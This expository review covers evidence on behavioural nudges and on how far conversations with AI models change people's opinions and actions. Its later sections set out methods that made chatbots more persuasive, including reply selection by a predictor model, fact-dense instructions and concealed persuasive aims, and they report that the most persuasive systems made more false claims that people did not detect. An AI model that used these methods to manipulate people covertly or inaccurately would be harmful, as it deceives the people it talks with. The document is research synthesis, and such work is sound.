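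These corrections could remove some real effects. They treat the larger effects of small studies as a sign of bias, but small studies sometimes test stronger nudges. An experimenter can talk face to face with 200 people but not with 20,000, and DellaVigna and Linos note that in-person nudges had smaller samples and may be more effective.

On their blog Data Colada, the psychologists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn rejected both the corrected and uncorrected averages (*Meaningless Means #1*, 2022). They looked up the most extreme results in two categories of the meta-analysis. The largest effect of a reminder, 1.18, came from a trial in which 46 adolescents wore sleep monitors and some received texts about bedtime. The texts had no detectable effect overall, but they lengthened sleep among the 20 white participants, and only that subgroup's result entered the meta-analysis. The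 largest effect on food choice, 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers who were served 50% more pasta ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told the bloggers that it had not involved a nudge. Another result in the food category came from people choosing from an imaginary menu.

Simmons and colleagues compare such an average to the mean height of three structures that are two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high. The mean is two, with no variation, but it is meaningless because the units differ. They also think the corrected results are implausible. Maier and colleagues found that financial nudges had an average effect of zero, with no sign of variation. Taken literally, this would mean that neither putting drivers into one type of car insurance by default nor reminding borrowers of a promise to repay has any effect.

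The journal average of 8.7 pp has similar problems. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the same bloggers traced its three largest effects to one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. A man dressed as an employee told shoppers that the organic bananas cost no more than other brands, and the organic share of sales apparently rose from 25% to 76%. But the researchers used the previous week's sales as the baseline instead of randomising shoppers to a control group. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the 37 largest of the 74 journal effects and dropped the faulty ones, which lowered the average to 6.4 pp, or about one extra action for every 16 people nudged. That is still more than four times the nudge units' average.

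In September 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack challenged the near-zero averages in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published on Replication Index. He noted that 91% of the effects in Mertens and colleagues' data are positive, and that they cluster just above zero with a long tail of large ones. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve with its peak near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models imply that researchers found many nudges that backfired and never published those results. But perhaps most nudges do very little, some do a lot and few backfire. The published data would look much the same in either case, so the near-zero averages depend on the assumption of symmetry.

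Schimmack seems to be right about this, but his next step is less persuasive. He calculates that, even in the critics' own models, the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, even though the treatments have no effect on average. The figure would help a policymaker only if she knew beforehand which nudges had positive effects. Schimmack also applied his own method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, to the positive results and estimated an average of 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate also excludes the negative results. He argues that nudging has no single effect, and he doesn't claim that 0.37 is one.

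The nudge units' records are useful here because they include trials whatever their results. If nudges backfired as often as they worked, a complete record should average about zero, but the units' average was clearly above zero, at 1.4 pp (standard error 0.3). If an SMD of 0.4 were typical, the average would have been many times larger. The units' SMD of about 0.05 is close to Maier and colleagues' corrected average, although it applies to letters and emails from public bodies, not to everything called a nudge.

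### What larger reviews add

Pooling more studies hasn't ended the disagreement. Conti and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect size was 0.27. One adjustment for publication bias raised it slightly to 0.29, but correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced it to 0.004. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of correction, and Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far. Only three of the 14 meta-analyses had been preregistered.

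*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of interventions, including financial incentives and "boosts", which teach people decision-making skills. It drew on 269 meta-analyses of 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a credible interval from 0.044 to 0.08, so the evidence for a small positive average is strong here. The corrected effects had a standard deviation of 0.129, about twice the average. If they followed a bell curve, about three in ten would be below zero, though Schimmack's objection to that assumption applies here too.

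The results for climate behaviour are more discouraging. An analysis listed in New Economics Papers' *nep-nud* (2025), a digest of new research on nudging, re-examined interventions asking households and individuals to change their behaviour to reduce emissions. Earlier work reported an average benefit of 0.093, including for light-touch methods such as social comparison. The new analysis attributes that benefit to publication bias and concludes that such interventions are unlikely to do much for the climate on average. It found only small differences between studies, so the average is less likely to hide a group of very effective nudges than it is in Mertens and colleagues' data.

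### Defaults, and the outcomes behind them

Szaszi and colleagues reasonably make an exception for defaults, which, unlike reminders, work on people who do nothing. In many situations, that is most people. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average *d* of 0.58 from 14 results on defaults, although the confidence interval is wide (0.17 to 1.00). Simmons and colleagues suggest that publication bias could even make defaults look weaker than they are, because researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone expects.

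Some defaults have only a small effect. The organisers of an economics conference asked some participants to tick a box if they wanted to pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions from their travel, and others to tick a box if they didn't. In the first group 39% paid, compared with 44% in the second. The effect may have been small because economists have firm views about fees or read forms carefully.

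The larger problem is that a default acts directly on one event, usually enrolment, while the outcome that matters comes later. In an invented example, a firm has 100 employees, and without automatic enrolment 50 of them join the pension plan and save 6% of their pay. The firm then enrols everyone at a default rate of 3%, and 90 stay in. Of the 50 who would have joined anyway, 25 now accept the default rate instead of choosing 6%. Participation rises by 80%, but average saving across all 100 employees rises by only 15%, from 3% of pay to 3.45%. The gain would be smaller still if some employees cashed in their pensions when they left, or borrowed more because their take-home pay was lower.

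A nudge that changes behaviour may do less for the outcome it is meant to improve. *Are behavioral economics interventions effective in increasing colorectal cancer screening uptake*, a systematic review, cites a study by Beshears and colleagues in which automatic enrolment had a statistically significant but small effect on how much employees accumulated for retirement in their first four years in a job. The review's own largest effect came from a trial that compared opt-out with opt-in messages about a bowel-cancer test. Many more people completed the test when they had to opt out. But completed tests are a surrogate outcome, like the cholesterol level of a patient on statins. A test saves a life only if a doctor acts on the result, and the researchers couldn't follow up the positive results.

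### When nudges work, and for how long

According to Conti and colleagues, Hu's team found average effects (before the small-study correction) of 0.45 for environmental behaviour and 0.33 for food, but only 0.17 for health, with a confidence interval that included zero. Conti and colleagues suggest that this is because many environmental and food outcomes are single choices, such as picking a dish, whereas taking tablets, exercising and keeping to a diet require the person to act again on each occasion. *More sustainable choices in the workplace*, a review of nudges in offices, similarly found that nudges worked best for simple actions that took little effort, and worse where people had to give up time or comfort. If the explanation is correct, nudges are weakest at the kind of behaviour that doctors most want to change. It is plausible but not established, because none of the differences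 between domains was statistically reliable in Hu and colleagues' analysis, and nobody has yet sorted the trials by whether the behaviour has to be repeated.

One trial, described in *Meaningless Means #2*, comes close to testing dose. Researchers sent "no junk mail" stickers to 800 homes with messages of increasing strength. With no message, 22% of homes put the sticker up. This rose to 25% with an explanation of how much waste junk mail causes, 29% with a warning that someone would come and check, and 35% with a small gift. Each step added a different ingredient, so the rise doesn't show the effect of a larger dose of the same nudge. With about 200 homes in each group, the individual steps of 3 to 6 percentage points could also be chance. According to the workplace review, combining nudges helps only when each one works in a different way, and can otherwise weaken the overall effect.

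Most nudges resemble drugs in that their effects fade when they stop. The clearest figures are for home energy reports, which repeatedly compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. Conti and colleagues estimate that the effect decays by 10% to 20% a year after the reports stop. At those rates, between a third and three-fifths of it would remain after five years. Most drugs' effects fade much faster, and the difference is probably due to households forming new habits. The effects of prompts to take the stairs seem less lasting. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* concludes that these prompts are promising while the sign is up, but that the effect seems to shrink after its removal, perhaps because people haven't formed a habit. A default such as automatic enrolment can keep working without repetition, because the inertia that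 stops people from opting out at first also stops them later.

Nudges can have side effects too. According to the screening review, a nudge that changes one behaviour may also change others. Few trials measure this, because most record a single outcome, such as whether someone attended an appointment. A clinic's records won't show, for example, whether a patient who came for a flu vaccine because of a text message skipped something else to be there.

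### Whether anyone can predict the effect

DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to forecast their results. The median forecast for nudges in journals was 6 percentage points, fairly close to the reported 8.7. For the nudge units, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, apparently because people who knew the published literature trusted it too much. People who worked with nudges professionally came much closer, with a median forecast of 1.95 points for the nudge units.

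Such errors lead to trials that are too small. The number of people a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a planner who expects an effect of 4 percentage points when the true effect is 1.4 will recruit only about an eighth of the people needed. The trial will probably either miss the effect or overestimate it.

Forecasting the average effect is also easier than forecasting the effect of a particular nudge. A health service choosing between four letters wants to know which will work best for its own patients, and the research offers little guidance on that. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, neither the technique nor the domain reliably predicted the size of the effect. Kaiser and colleagues found substantial variation that they couldn't explain, and Szaszi and colleagues write that researchers have barely identified the conditions under which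 nudges work. The bloggers at Data Colada are more hopeful about judgement. They think someone who knows exactly what the nudge is, and has read the best studies of similar ones, can often make a sensible prediction, for instance that texts reminding people of an appointment will have a small positive effect.

The usual alternative to predicting which letter will work best is to test all four and keep the winner, and a computer system that learns from people's responses can automate this. Testing takes large numbers of people. If all four letters add exactly 1.4 pp, only luck decides which one wins. If the health service also compares them with one control group the same size as each letter's group, the winner will look about 0.2 pp better than it is in a trial with the precision of a typical nudge-unit trial. With the precision of a typical journal trial, the error rises to about 1.6 pp,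 which makes the letter's apparent effect more than double its true effect.

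## How far conversation with AI changes opinions

Before chatbots, attempts to change political opinions on a large scale had very small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments. The average advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small regardless of the message, sponsor or audience. Unlike an advertisement, though, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections.

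### Conspiracy theories and elections

An early sign that conversation might do better came from a study of people who believed in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked participants to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its starting level, so a believer who began at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The participants also became more doubtful about conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

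The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20%. Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

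Follow-up studies suggest that the effect holds under a range of conditions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it persists when participants think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't seem to require special trust in machines. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended it to beliefs deeply rooted in ethnic and religious prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on days-old theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared eight versions of the conversation, and according to the study's earlier abstract, the effect held under most of the changes.

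However, belief in conspiracy theories is probably unusually easy to change with this method. Nearly all the good evidence is on one side, and many believers may never have heard a detailed reply to their own reasons. Most political questions have decent arguments on both sides, and people have already heard many of them.

Elections are a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preference more than video advertisements typically do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people moved towards the candidate they had liked less. Nature Asia (2025) reports that policy arguments with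 facts and evidence worked better than arguments about the candidates' personal qualities.

It is unclear how well the result would carry over to a real campaign, because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect, so this knowledge probably made them harder to persuade. But unlike most voters, they had agreed to pay attention, which may have made them easier to persuade.

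### What makes an AI more persuasive

The broadest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each feature of the AI added.

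| What changed | Effect before the change (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
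| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row helps explain why these effects are so much larger than those of campaign advertisements. A short written message from the same AI, which anyone could print on a leaflet, had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Much of the gap between AI and ordinary campaigning must therefore come from the setting, in which people read an argument carefully and report their opinion straight afterwards. Participants were also rating policies, and many people have weaker views about policies than about presidential candidates.

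Model size matters less than many people expected. Among open-source models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.8 points. Among commercial models, the relationship was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers train commercial models further after their initial training, in different and mostly secret ways, and this "post-training" can matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

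*Persuasion training* took two forms. In one, the researchers trained open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Some of those conversations may have ranked highly partly because the participant was easy to move, in which case copying the AI's side would teach a model little. The other method, which worked better, used a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can run models of this size on a laptop, so a persuasive AI doesn't require a large company's resources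 or permission.

*Instructions* made a similar difference. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight, including a basic one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the basic instruction. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on asking sympathetic questions and exchanging personal experiences. Human persuaders may use these techniques more skilfully than the models did. *Personal data* never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers tried.

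An organisation that wanted to persuade people would use all of these features together. To estimate their combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used part of the data to find the most persuasive combination and the rest to measure its effect. This avoids the error a health service makes when it judges the best of four letters by the same trial that picked it. The combined effect was 15.9 points on average, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

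### AI against expert persuaders

Any well-prepared person might be able to shift someone's opinion by 9 or 16 points in a ten-minute conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI and humans the same task. Software randomly assigned each participant to a typed conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuaders discussed one of ten British policy questions with them, usually for about 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement before and afterwards.

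The researchers recruited strong opponents from three groups. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the policy questions. The third group was professional canvassers, hired at £140 an hour, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Earlier field experiments had found that canvassers can durably change political attitudes in long conversations. The best performers across the three groups could win up to £1,000.

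| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The questions a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

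The AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points in the first two studies. (The leads in the table come from more than one statistical model, so they don't all equal 13.9 minus the human figure.) To try to close the gap, the researchers coached the debaters, who could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

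Comparing this effect with a medicine's depends on how much people's answers varied. If answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and 13.9 points would be a standardised mean difference of about 0.48. The typical drugs in Leucht and colleagues' review had effects of about 0.4. On the same assumption, the 2016 campaign advertisements had an effect of about 0.04. A single conversation can therefore have about as large an effect as a typical drug, but only on a surrogate outcome that researchers measured minutes later.

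AI also outperformed individual humans consistently. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies, with two estimates for each debater who returned after coaching. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest, 9.9 points, was 4.0 points below it. This comparison is not fully decisive, because each person held too few conversations to measure their skill precisely, and the statistical method pulls such noisy estimates towards the average of the person's group. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were nominally significantly better than AI. But chance alone would produce about 16 such results if all the humans were exactly as good as AI, so these three are not good evidence that anyone was more persuasive than AI.

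The lead held on all ten policy questions, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. It was larger among people who began with a low opinion of the policy (8.7 points) than among those who began with a high one (3.7), perhaps because the second group had less room to move. These figures are averages, so they don't measure the effect on any individual.

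Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some opponents near the middle of the scale might have switched sides after any conversation, so the AI may not account for all of the 48%. The difference between AI and humans, 16.5 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the AI's effect. It amounts to about one extra convert for every six opponents who talked to an AI instead of a person.

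Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and obliged them. This could inflate all the effects, but it wouldn't easily explain why AI was more persuasive than humans, since participants had the same reasons to oblige both. Mere politeness also wouldn't explain why a small part of the effect remained months later, or why AI raised more money than the canvassers in a separate study.

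The typed format is a more serious limitation. The website disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Debaters took about 95 seconds to produce 54 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a person could say nearly 240 words in that time, not far short of the AI's average reply of 294. Hackenburg and colleagues note that humans might do better or worse in speech or face to face, and that strangers may be poor substitutes for the friends and doctors people already trust. Their result is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, an increasingly common way to campaign, but debating and canvassing mostly happen aloud.

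### Why AI wins

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that AI changes people's minds more often than debaters do because it can supply more information, which gives people more reasons to change their minds. An AI begins its reply in less than a second and writes over five times as many words as a debater. Over a whole conversation, it writes roughly 1,900 words and makes about 37 checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a policy in another country.

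To test the first step in this chain, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a slower AI that, like the debaters, waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words each time. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the fast AI's, and it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the slower AI for as many turns as with the fast one, so the fast AI's advantage didn't come from holding their attention for longer.

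Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that speed and length together cause most of AI's lead, but it doesn't show which of the two matters or why. The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 to about 12, but it also left less room to explain each claim and gave people more time to think of objections. Afterwards, participants rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower on its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, and 6 to 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. This suggests that information was the most important loss, though not the only one.

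The evidence that the number of claims matters is a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, including the groups of humans, the AI models and the slowed-down versions, and found that the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. On that scale, each doubling of the claims goes with the same gain, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40, which resembles the diminishing returns from a higher dose of a drug. But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and 13 averages are few. A persuader who makes many claims may also be clearer, better informed or quicker, and any of these could explain the effect.

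The 2025 experiments add some support, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions given to the AI. The instruction to use facts produced the most claims and the largest effect, and across the eight instructions each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few instructions the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, including different models and kinds of training, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is not a direct test either, because an instruction to use facts changes more than the number of facts.

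The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, which is hard to explain if persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Coaching had raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. Either the debaters had some other skill that made up the difference, or the number of claims partly reflects something else, such as how detailed the explanations are. In a statistical model that included the slowed-down AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although this could be chance.

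Even if the claims are what change people's minds, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also not weigh the claims at all, and simply take a large number of them as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, but which one is right affects whether the influence counts as rational persuasion. A person has reasoned well if she finds the one argument that answers her doubts, but she may not have reasoned at all if she was overwhelmed by 37 claims that she had no time to examine.

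A better experiment would randomly vary the number of claims while keeping the length and speed of the replies about the same. This looks feasible, because length and the number of claims can vary separately. In *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be concise cut the AI's output from 1,226 words to 588 but its claims only from 26.2 to 17.7. An instruction to leave out facts produced more words than the concise version (829) but far fewer claims (7.1). AI models are also likely to make more claims in future. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer model with the same persuasive instructions made nearly three times as many claims per message as the models of 2025.

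### Whether the claims have to be true

Systems that made more claims often made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of human professionals. The share was lower for many of the most persuasive systems. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version's share was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. With the most persuasive combination of features, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Since that combination also produced four times as many claims, a typical conversation would contain nearly seven false ones instead of about one.

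The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations also made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked from the original conspiracy experiments as true.

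False claims also don't appear to reduce persuasion. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Science News describes the same pattern in the election experiments. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

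The accuracy of what people hear therefore depends mainly on the model and on whoever writes its instructions. Some of the AI systems in the contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. In a commentary on the election experiments quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful, because their knowledge varies by subject. In all three countries, the AI systems that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

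## Whether AI can move people to act

A person can change her mind without changing what she does, because a better argument doesn't remove the other obstacles to acting. Maya may finish a conversation with an AI convinced that a daily walk would do her good. But the walk takes half an hour and makes her knees sore. She may also lack the opportunity, because she works late or has no safe route after dark. And at half past five she habitually sits down in front of the television, whatever she thinks of walking.

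People can also act without changing their minds. Suppose a campaigner asks an opponent and a supporter of a tree-protection law to sign a petition for it. The opponent rates the law 20 out of 100. A very good conversation might raise that to 40, a large effect for persuasion research, but she still wouldn't sign. The supporter rates the law 95 before and after, but he signs because this is the first time anyone has asked him. Converting opponents and mobilising supporters are different tasks, and an experiment that measures only opinions will miss the supporter's signature.

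### The petition experiments

In their 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in 14,779 British adults. Participants chatted by text with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to sign a particular petition without revealing that aim. The petitions came from real campaigns, such as one for proportional representation and one against facial recognition. Afterwards everyone could sign, including the control group, who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

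The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment also used different instructions and some different petitions, so we can't conclude from the larger effect that AI had become more persuasive.

In the first experiment, participants could also help the organisation behind the petition in other ways. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment, or about 8 pence. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let it keep the money raised during the study rather than redirect it to another charity. Only one task in the experiments took sustained effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned the organisation 3 pence. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no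 longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies from research on persuasion. Depending on the strategy, the AI might describe an injustice vividly, help the participant plan when and how to sign, ask for a series of growing commitments, or ask how the participant would feel later about having done nothing. All eight worked, from supplying facts about the issue, which added 16.2 points, to letting the AI combine all the other strategies, which added 23.7. The differences were larger than chance would easily produce, but the weakest strategy still had about two-thirds of the effect of the strongest. Effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

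Such different strategies probably got such similar results because of something they share, such as several minutes spent on the issue. No group read a leaflet about the petition instead of talking to an AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a conversation, or an AI.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a fairly strong relationship is still possible. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from about −0.60 to 0.79, respectively.

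There is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way (12 and 13 points). How much participants said they had learned also correlated closely with the effect on support (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Packing a conversation with claims, which seems to explain much of AI's success in changing opinions, therefore doesn't seem to be what gets people to act.

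This could be because converting people is different from mobilising them. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and it won signatures mainly among those who did. New facts may matter to someone undecided, whereas a supporter already accepts the case and only needs a reason to act now. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions had been too close to the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that this didn't account for the pattern.

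### Why a 20-point gain is not like a drug's

In purely numerical terms, the gain of 19.7 percentage points in signatures matches the effect of antipsychotics on mania. If 20% to 60% of the control group signs, this gain converts to a standardised mean difference of roughly 0.44 to 0.53, a little above that of the median psychiatric drug.

But a gain in percentage points depends heavily on how many people were already close to acting. Suppose that willingness to act follows a bell curve, that people act when their willingness exceeds the threshold for that action, and that a conversation raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation. The table shows the results for three invented actions.

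| Cost of the action | Act without the push | Act with the push | Gain | People per extra action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 pp | 5 |
| High | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 pp | 23 |
| Very high | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 pp | about 200 |

The influence is the same in every row of the table. Signing a petition is likely to be near the top, because many participants already agreed with the cause and were at a keyboard with a minute to spare. The same influence could produce a gain of 20 points for signing a petition and almost none for a harder action.

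Treating mania is also harder, because the drug has to suppress an illness for weeks, whatever the patient decides from moment to moment. The AI only has to secure one favourable decision, a few minutes after presenting its argument.

The participants were also paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to using AI in this way. The average government nudge raised the share of recipients who acted by 1.4 percentage points. If the AI's effect is 19.7 points among people who have the conversation and zero among everyone else, about 7% of the people a campaign contacts would have to talk to the AI for seven minutes to match the nudge.

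### Giving money away

Giving away money should be a stricter test than signing. In their last experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what donations achieve.

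Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Most of this 14.7-pence difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and because nobody could give more than £1, the extra donors account for at most about 6 pence of the difference.

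The gain, as a share of the bonus, is over four times the 4.9% in the first petition experiment, where the AI was trying to get a signature. This suggests that AI mainly increases the particular act it asks for. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments also used different charities, AI models and bonuses.

People probably find it easier to give away a pound they have just received from researchers than to commit to a monthly payment from their bank account. The canvassers were again typing instead of speaking. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

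### Compared with one-sided written information

The control groups in the petition and donation experiments heard no argument for the cause. Akbulut and colleagues gave AI a harder test in nine experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their control group read cards favouring one side, and the other participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side.

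Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their decisions had real consequences. In each domain, the researchers tested whether people would make a commitment in principle and whether they would risk or give up some of their bonus.

| Domain | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
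|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition: AI did better than the cards | Donate to a campaign group: no detectable difference |
| Finance | Consult a financial adviser: no detectable difference | Invest a bonus in the chosen funds: AI did better than the cards |
| Health | Consult a health adviser: no detectable difference | Give up a bonus for a trial of the supplement: no detectable difference |

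The AI did detectably better in only two of the six tests. The petition test was also easier than the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because participants only had to say they were willing to sign anonymously.

The health results don't show that AI can't influence health behaviour. The health cards, which presented reviews from invented focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the AI had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made its responses duller. The AI's effect on behaviour in one domain was a poor predictor of its effect in another.

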